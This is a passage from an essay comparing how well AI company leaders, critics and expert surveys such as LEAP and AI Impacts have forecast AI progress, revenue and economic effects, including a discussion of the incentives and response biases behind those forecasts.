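In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, the first prediction had plainly not come true across the software industry, though he said it had for many teams at Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs xAI and had earlier promised a million driverless Tesla taxis for 2020, predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

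Todd finds that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. If the same rule applied to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. Nobody knows whether a rule based on short forecasts works for longer ones, but even this mild correction puts much of the range beyond five years.

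Leaders also make claims that are hard to score. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will exist "pretty soon". LEAP asked experts a similar but more precise question about when three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each first report a value of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2032 and a 5 per cent chance by the end of 2027. If no such company exists in 2028, that will be consistent with the experts' forecast, but it will not prove Altman wrong because he gave no date.

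Critics of these leaders have also been wrong. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

### From benchmarks to the economy

Someone who predicts AI test scores well may be bad at predicting economic change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists, who also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

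Benchmark forecasters also have the advantage of frequent correction, because a new model comes out every few weeks and anyone can see whether its score is above or below the trend. No economy has yet adopted AI that can do most office work, so people forecasting its economic effects have no earlier errors to learn from.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But this is very weak evidence about who is right about 2031, because someone who expects a transformation in 2030 and someone who expects none this century could both have predicted little effect by 2026.

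The figures on revenue and use are more informative, because they show whether people find AI worth paying for. Forecasters underestimated both. According to Portfolio, the median LEAP expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030. If that measures the same thing as the figure of 5.7 per cent for the end of 2025, the share would have to grow by only about 26 per cent a year, which looks low beside the growth in revenue. But even a much higher share wouldn't necessarily mean a transformation, because AI may save a few minutes of each assisted hour or most of it.

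Todd predicted that the leading companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. He says this is the only one of his forecasts that might prove too high, and that it is still within his confidence interval. If revenue does fall short, that will be a small sign that the lesson of the last 18 months, to expect more than seems reasonable, can also produce forecasts that are too high.

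### Who answers and what they gain

Leaders of AI companies have some of the best information about AI, but they also have the most to gain from exciting forecasts, because they need investors, customers and new staff. *The Economist*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, suspects that they make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". The AI Impacts survey, however, probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because they publish less than they used to. These researchers see new models months before other people do, so having too few of them may make the survey's dates too late.

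Only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts looked for this problem in 2023, and Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes bias from differences in, say, seniority less of a concern, but AI Impacts can't know what non-respondents think about AGI. A comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggests that paying participants reduces the bias towards people with strong views, although it may attract more junior researchers.

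Organisations that worry about AI risk have reasons to favour early dates, because urgency brings them attention and donations. Many of their staff also joined because they already expected AGI soon. Sceptics have incentives too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the limits of deep learning, and LeCun is raising money for a different approach. All this is a reason to give more weight to forecasts with dates and numbers that anyone can check, though it doesn't make any of them wrong.

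LEAP asks for such forecasts and tracks them over time, which makes it more useful than most surveys, even though its experts have underestimated the pace of progress. Its rewards work best for questions that resolve soon, because participants who make a careless forecast about 2031 won't find out for five years whether it was wrong, and may never find out about one for 2050. Metaculus has the same problem, and its users are volunteers who chose to spend their time on the subject.
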